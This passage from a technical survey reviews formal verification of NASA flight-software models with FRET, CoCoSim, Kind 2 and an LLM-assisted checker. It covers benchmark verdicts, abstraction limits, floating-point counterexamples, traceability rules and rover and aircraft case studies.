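| Total | 74 | 69 | 64 | 23 | 23 | 18 |

Kind 2 decided 46 of the 64 requirements it analysed. Six models took less than two and a half minutes each, and the other four reached the time limit. The 23 invalid verdicts include conflicts like FSM-003 and, as explained below, some false counterexamples, so not every invalid verdict means a faulty model or component.

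The five requirements that the team formalized but Kind 2 couldn't analyse all concern the Beaver autopilot as a whole. Kind 2 analysed the eight that concern only its Roll Autopilot component in less than a second each. For these the team used modular verification, in which the engineer attaches the contract to the subsystem it concerns and checks that subsystem alone. A proof obtained this way still holds inside the full model as long as the rest of the model respects the contract's assumptions, but a counterexample may not occur there, because it can use inputs that the rest of the model would never supply. The team used modular verification for 20 of the 69 formalized requirements.

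The whole-aircraft requirements failed on the full model, which contains an algebraic loop, meaning that signals depend on each other within the same step. If x = y + 1 and y = x/2, neither can be computed first. Simulink solves such equations numerically and gets x = 2 and y = 1, but Lustre forbids them. Kind 2 at first missed the loop because of a bug, which its developers confirmed. After they fixed it, Kind 2 could no longer analyse the full model at all. Simulink Design Verifier accepted the model but left these requirements undecided. Size doesn't explain the failure, and neither does the complexity of the formulas, since the team successfully checked formulas of the longest kind, [in, regular, always], on a subsystem.

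Champion and colleagues provide better evidence that working by component helps with large models. They checked part of the control system of a medium-sized transport aircraft in about 400 seconds by working from the bottom up and replacing components with their contracts. When they replaced only the non-linear expressions and analysed the rest as one piece, two hours weren't enough to finish the analysis.

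SMT solvers typically don't support sines and cosines and do poorly with square roots, so the team replaced such blocks with abstractions, which keep some facts about a function and drop the rest. For x = sqrt(y), they required x * x = y and x >= 0, which allowed Kind 2 to prove two more requirements in the airspeed monitor. For trigonometric functions, they gave only bounds. An abstraction of this kind allows everything the real function does and more, so a proof also holds for the real function, but a counterexample may not. For example, when the cosine was restricted only to values between -1 and 1, Kind 2 produced a counterexample in which cos(0) was 0 instead of 1.

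Solvers usually can't treat a matrix as a single object, so each matrix operation becomes many operations on individual numbers. The effector blender inverts matrices, and all three of its formalized requirements stayed undecided. The neural network has 699 blocks in two hidden layers, and neither Kind 2 nor Simulink Design Verifier could decide any of its four requirements. Continuous-time blocks had to be replaced with discrete-time versions before analysis, so a proof about them covers only the discrete-time versions.

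MathWorks' licence prevents users from publishing detailed comparisons with Simulink Design Verifier, so Mavridou and colleagues describe their results only in general terms. They say that Kind 2 and Design Verifier performed similarly on seven models. On the other three, Kind 2 gave answers with the help of abstractions, while Design Verifier mostly gave none. Design Verifier was faster overall.

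### SpecVerify's second look

In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025), Weiqi Wang, Marie Farrell, Lucas Cordeiro and Liping Zhao of the University of Manchester tried a different route on nine of the models. Farrell has also published with Mavridou, so the two groups aren't strangers. Their system, SpecVerify, works as follows:

1. A MathWorks tool translates the Simulink model into C code.
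2. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the English requirement and the code, and writes a semi-formal specification that a person can inspect.
3. Claude turns the specification into assertions, which are conditions in the C code that must hold when it runs.
4. ESBMC, a model checker for C, looks for a run that breaks an assertion.

Claude thus replaces FRETISH and the architectural mapping. Wang and colleagues left out the Beaver autopilot because they couldn't find a library it needs.

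SpecVerify and CoCoSim each gave correct answers for 27 of the 58 requirements, or 46.5%, counting both proofs and disproofs. Another 29 requirements were not settled by any method, so each tool missed only two of those that could be settled by at least one. SpecVerify got one more requirement right than CoCoSim on both the integrator and the guidance model, and one fewer on both the airspeed monitor and the Euler transformation. The autopilot state machine accounted for 13 of each tool's 27 correct answers, and according to a footnote, its requirements served as training cases. Without them, each tool gave 14 correct answers out of 45, or 31%.

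The errors that Wang and colleagues found in the 2020 results are more informative than the tie. In the monitor for REG-003, a connection that should have added one to a count led to a constant 0 instead, so the monitor could miss cases where an input went above 50. Wang and colleagues call this a human error, so it probably arose in a part that the NASA team wrote or connected by hand.

They also attribute six of CoCoSim's errors to its approximation of sine and cosine. These are probably the six invalid verdicts on the Euler transformation, the model that produced cos(0) = 0, although the paper doesn't identify them. If so, at most 17 of the 23 invalid verdicts in 2020 result from a real problem in a model or requirement.

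The third finding concerns the triplex signal monitor, which has to pick the middle of three sensor values. It chooses the value closest to their mean, which in exact arithmetic is always the middle one. ESBMC found a failure with inputs of about 1.8 × 10²⁴, 2.0 and 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Floating-point numbers keep only a limited number of digits, so the two small values are lost to rounding when the program adds them to the huge one. They then appear equally far from the mean, and the program picks the smallest value instead of 2.0. Kind 2 couldn't find this failure because it calculated with exact numbers. No working sensor would report 10²⁴, and a limit on the inputs would exclude this case, but the proof did not show that such a limit was needed.

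Integer arithmetic can cause similar differences. Ishii, Tomita and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers*, note that multiplying 127 by 2 in an 8-bit Simulink block gives -2 or 127, depending on a setting. They tested ten block types and found that even the 2025 version of Simulink Design Verifier matched the simulator in only 96% of cases on average. An SMT-based checker matched it in every case, after the tests had helped the team fix many bugs. Nobody appears to have tested CoCoSim and Kind 2 in this way, so it is unclear how often their verdicts would differ from the simulator's results.

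SpecVerify has weaknesses too. Wang and colleagues judged 46 of Claude's 58 formalizations logically equivalent to the NASA team's. Among the rest, Claude misunderstood some requirements and swapped two requirements' assertions. It also left out an assumption that the aircraft's weight is above zero, which the NASA team had added although the requirements document doesn't mention it. Wang and colleagues describe the process as fully automatic, but checking Claude's output took them considerable manual work, and they acknowledge that misreadings get through without human review. The C programs were also short, at 41 to 251 lines.

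Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and current models would probably misread fewer requirements. That alone wouldn't settle many of the open cases, because ESBMC ran out of time on most of them. A stronger model would also have to help with the proofs, for example by suggesting intermediate facts for the checker to use. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the benchmark with 2026 models or with Kind 2 version 3.0.0, and the NASA team doesn't appear to have published a reply about the errors in its 2020 results.

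## Traceability in NASA projects, from hazards to running code

Traceability means that an engineer can start from a requirement and find its design, code and test results, or start from a piece of code and find the requirement that justifies it. NASA (2022) requires this in NPR 7150.2D, its software engineering rules, which expire on 8 March 2027. Project managers must "perform, record, and maintain bi-directional traceability" between pairs of items, which NASA lists for each class of software. Classes A to C include the software that flies on spacecraft and aircraft, class D covers research software, and class F covers general office computing.

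| Link | Classes A to C | Class D | Class F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-level requirements to software requirements | yes | | yes |
| Software requirements to system hazards | yes | yes | |
| Software requirements to design components | yes | | |
| Design components to code | yes | | |
| Software requirements to verification | yes | yes | yes |
| Software requirements to non-conformances (recorded defects) | yes | yes | yes |

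The corresponding document for civil aircraft is DO-178C, which Mavridou and colleagues cite as one of the standards that mandate requirements-driven development. It calls for trace data in both directions between system requirements, two levels of software requirements, and source code, and between requirements, tests, and test results.

A trace link can be just a spreadsheet entry that pairs two items, but FRET and CoCoSim generate one item from the other. *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* notes that each contract carries the name of its requirement, and that FRET's "rationale" field can hold the original English. When a requirement changes, FRET updates the formula automatically, but an engineer has to export the contract again.

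### From hazards to requirements

In *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance* (2021), Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues followed a rover's design from its hazards onwards. The rover explores a square grid indoors, visits every spot that is hotter than expected, avoids obstacles and recharges when necessary. Four formal methods experts invented it, rather than taking it from an actual mission, to find out how well their tools worked together.

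One of those tools was AdvoCATE, which NASA Ames developed for building assurance cases. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence attached to each step. The team identified 25 hazards, including two at the top level: losing the rover, and ending the inspection before the rover had visited every hot spot. From these they derived 28 requirements. The chain for the battery runs as follows:

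1. Running out of battery is one cause of losing the rover.
2. Requirement R1 states that the rover shall not run out of battery.
3. In FRETISH this becomes *Navigation shall always satisfy battery > 0.*
4. FRET generates the formula `H(battery > 0)` and a contract.
5. Kind 2 proves the contract in under 20 seconds, using the contracts of two components, the battery monitor and the hardware interface.
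6. In AdvoCATE, the claim about R1 rests on four others: the FRETISH sentence matches the English, CoCoSim's results are trustworthy, the design is the same in every tool, and the proof is valid.

Software produced the formula, the contract, the proof and a skeleton of the argument. People did the hazard analysis, wrote the requirements and compared the FRETISH with the English. They also compared the versions of the design in AdvoCATE, Simulink, Kind 2 and Event-B, and typed some results into AdvoCATE because of problems with the automatic import. The proof of R1 assumes that the battery monitor and the interface satisfy their contracts, and Bourbouh and colleagues describe no check of either component's implementation.

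For the seven requirements that needed a quantifier, the team wrote placeholders like `forAll i` in the sentences and put real quantifiers into the Lustre code.

R3 requires the rover to visit all reachable hot spots. Kind 2 proved it in minutes on a 3-by-3 grid and in hours on a 4-by-4 grid, but returned no result on larger grids after several days. The same 4-by-4 limit applied to R3.3, which requires the rover to choose the hottest unvisited spot as its goal. The team couldn't check R2, the requirement to avoid collisions, on the whole system because they had no CoCoSim model of the vision component.

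Bourbouh and colleagues used Event-B for the route planner. Event-B is a method based on set theory, and its properties are proved with a theorem prover, so the size of the grid doesn't matter. The team translated six requirements into Event-B by hand, using the FRETISH as a guide. However, *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) shows that four of the six are axioms, which the model assumes without proof. The two that had to be proved are that planned routes contain no obstacles and that the rover picks the shortest route. An obstacle-free plan prevents a collision only if the vision component has found the obstacles and the rover knows its own position. Bourbouh's team concluded that this last condition would need physical testing.

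### From broad requirements to detailed ones

The first link in NASA's table joins higher-level requirements to more detailed ones. *FRETting about Requirements* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Maynooth University in Ireland worked on this link with an aerospace company. No one on the team had helped to develop FRET. They received 14 English requirements, 20 test cases and a Simulink model for an aircraft engine controller. After ten months of monthly meetings, they had 42 FRETISH requirements: 14 "parents" that followed the English closely and 28 more detailed "children".

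The first parent requirement is that the controller meet its control objectives "under sensor faults, while tracking pilot commands". In the test cases, a sensor fault meant a reading too far from its normal value or no reading at all. The company's engineers explained that there were only three objectives, so the parent requirement has three child requirements. They also explained that the requirement applies from when the engine's output strays too far from its target until it is close again, a condition missing from the English. The company found the FRETISH "much more clear" than its own requirements.

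FRET stores the link between parent and child requirements but doesn't check it, so a child could contradict its parent without warning. *Plenty to FRET About* still describes the link as purely organisational in November 2026. The Maynooth team suggested defining it as formal refinement, which would require a proof that the child allows nothing the parent forbids.

The exported contracts can also differ from the sentences. The 14 parent requirements specify no timing, which FRET interprets as "eventually", so the controller may meet its objectives some time after a fault begins. The printed contract for the first parent is false at every step where a fault has begun and the objectives haven't yet been met. That works for a single evaluation at the end of a run, but Kind 2 requires a guarantee to be true at every step. A controller that recovers one step after the fault would therefore fail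 the check even though it satisfies the sentence. The child requirements avoid this problem because they all use "until".

The team then struggled to produce the contracts and attach them to the Simulink model. In their 2025 review, Farrell and colleagues attribute this to the size of the model, which came directly from industry, and believe that NASA has since improved the translation. The review gives no Kind 2 verdicts for the controller.

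### From requirements to a model

The route worked on a larger scale in Troupe, a NASA Ames project to develop teams of 4 to 10 rovers that map an area together. Each rover maps its own zone, and the rovers pass data along to a base station. Hejase, Katis and Mavridou, in *Design, Formalization, and Verification of Decision Making for Intelligent Systems*, checked the part of the software that decides what a rover does next. That part is a state machine whose larger states contain smaller ones. For example, "characterize zone" contains "drive", "acquire" and "transmit".

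The team broke the mission down into goals and tasks by hand, wrote four sentence templates, and filled them in to get 196 requirements. FRET generated the contracts, and CoCoSim attached them to the model.

| Template | What it requires | Requirements | Average time (seconds) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default state entry | On entering a larger state, the rover starts in a particular smaller one | 17 | 6.55 | Valid |
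| State transition | An event moves the rover from one state to another | 95 | 12.87 | Invalid |
| Event status | An event is true exactly when certain flags have held for a set number of steps | 45 | 22.01 | Valid |
| Parameter list | Each lowest-level state sets certain outputs, such as speed | 39 | 6.05 | Valid |

The analysis took 48 minutes and 23 seconds, including the translation into Lustre. This appears to be the time for the first run, in which the transition requirements failed. Hejase and colleagues give no time for the second run.

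The paper includes one counterexample to the requirement *Upon (state = Acquire & segment_done) DM shall at the next timepoint satisfy state = Transmit*, where DM is the decision-making component and the event names are simplified. The requirement means that a rover that has finished mapping a segment of its zone should send the data.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `segment_done` | F | T | F | T | T |
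| `zone_done` | T | F | F | F | T |
| State | Idle | Drive to zone | Drive within zone | Acquire | Approach relay location |
| Requirement holds | T | T | T | T | F |

At step 3 the rover is acquiring data and the segment is done, so it should be transmitting at step 4. Instead, it leaves for the place where it will relay other rovers' data, because the event `zone_done` has become true and the model gives priority to transitions between larger states.

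Hejase and colleagues found a second mismatch. The requirement uses the value of `segment_done` from the step before the transition, while the model uses the current value. This didn't cause the failure, since `segment_done` is true at both steps. If it were true at step 3 and false at step 4, the rover would stay in Acquire and the requirement would fail for that reason alone.

The run is also unrealistic because `segment_done` switches from true to false and back in consecutive steps. Its event-status requirement rules this out, since `segment_done` is true only when a mapping flag has held for four steps in a row. As with the Beaver's roll angle, Kind 2 could assign these values because the events are inputs. The priority problem would still occur with realistic events if a rover finished its last segment and its zone at the same step.

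The team rewrote the transition requirements and proved the new versions with Kind 2. This requirement became *Upon (state = Acquire) DM shall at the next timepoint satisfy (segment_done & !stage_done & !zone_done) => state = Transmit*, where `stage_done` is another event with higher priority.

According to the team's mission description, a rover should start relaying once it has mapped its zone and transmitted the data. In the counterexample, it starts relaying without having transmitted the last segment. The new requirement excludes this case, so the proof doesn't show whether the behavior is acceptable or whether the rest of the software prevents it.

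The other gap comes from the word "upon", which makes the condition a trigger. The new condition becomes true only when the rover enters Acquire, so the requirement applies only to the following step. Suppose the rover enters Acquire at step 3 and finishes the segment at step 10. The original requirement covered step 10, but the new one doesn't, so a model that never transmitted after step 4 would still pass. Replacing "upon" with "whenever" would fix this. The Troupe model may well satisfy that stronger requirement, but the published proof doesn't show that it does.

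### From requirements to a running program

A proof about a model doesn't cover the program that eventually runs. In *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*, Pressburger, Katis and colleagues went from FRET to code without using CoCoSim. The aircraft is a NASA concept that takes off on lifting rotors and cruises on its wings with a rear propeller. The team had diagrams of the aircraft's control modes but no English requirements, so they wrote 53 directly in FRETISH.

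Realizability checking also showed the team that its first version of the requirements covered when the aircraft must change mode but not when it must stay in one. A system could jump from flying on its wings to flying on its rotors and still satisfy every requirement, so the team added "stay" requirements. Troupe's four templates include no such requirements, so a rover that changed state without any event could satisfy all of its transition requirements. In another check, the team expected a strong wind to make the requirements impossible to satisfy, but FRET found a solution in which the aircraft flew backwards.

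FRET exports the requirements' formulas and variable types to Ogma, a NASA tool that translates them for Copilot. Copilot, also a NASA tool, generates monitors in C that use a predictable amount of time and memory, as flight software must. Programmers still have to connect each monitor to the program's data and write the code that responds to a violation.

The team ran three monitors in a flight simulator:

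- The rear propeller is on except in hover control.
- The flight control surfaces, once off, stay off while the airspeed is 40 knots or less.
- The wind speed is at most 30 knots.

Such monitors check the values the program computes, so they can catch errors introduced after the model was finished. They cover only the runs that take place, and they report a violation after it has happened.

A single gust above 30 knots unexpectedly left the wind monitor's warning on after the wind had dropped, because FRET translates "always" as "historically". This behavior is correct for a proof but unhelpful to a pilot, so the team added a reset button that erases the monitor's history.

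### Exports to other checkers

Several other tools can use FRET requirements. *Plenty to FRET About* lists R2U2, which monitors requirements while a vehicle or robot is running. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has connected FRET to PLCverif, its checker for the programmable controllers that run industrial equipment.

In December 2025, Mavridou and colleagues added probabilistic requirements to FRET. One example requires an aircraft's sensor system to detect an obstruction on the runway at the next step with a probability above 0.99. Kind 2 can only determine whether something always holds, so FRET translates these requirements into a probabilistic logic for PRISM and similar checkers. The team could express 334 of the 391 requirements they collected, including all 21 from the aerospace company RTX. Most of the others needed time limits that FRET doesn't support, such as "between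 0.5 and 2 time units".

PRISM works on a model that gives the probability of each change of state, and an ordinary Simulink model doesn't contain those probabilities. RTX checked its requirements against a separate PRISM model. A project that also has a Simulink model would have to show by other means that both models describe the same system. FRET's realizability check ignores probabilities and treats "with probability above 0.9" as "always", so it can report a conflict between requirements that allow exceptions.

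### Evidence of use in flight

Neither these case studies nor the Lockheed Martin benchmark shows the full route, from FRETISH through CoCoSim and Kind 2, used on software that flew. NASA or a contractor may have used this route on a mission without publishing it. NASA requires flight software to have a link from design components to code, but the Simulink studies give no example of one because none of them follows a proved model into the code of a finished vehicle.

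Published work that uses monitors comes closer to real hardware. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for grasping spent rocket stages in orbit. It was nearly finished when the team wrote 20 requirements in FRETISH and built monitors from them by hand. The monitors ran in simulation and on a physical test bed on the ground, where they exposed errors in the requirements. NASA's Monitoring ICAROUS project, which the Maynooth team cites, used FRET and Copilot to build monitors for software that flies unmanned aircraft. This approach also bypasses CoCoSim, so even a successful flight would support the requirements and monitors, not the Simulink proofs.
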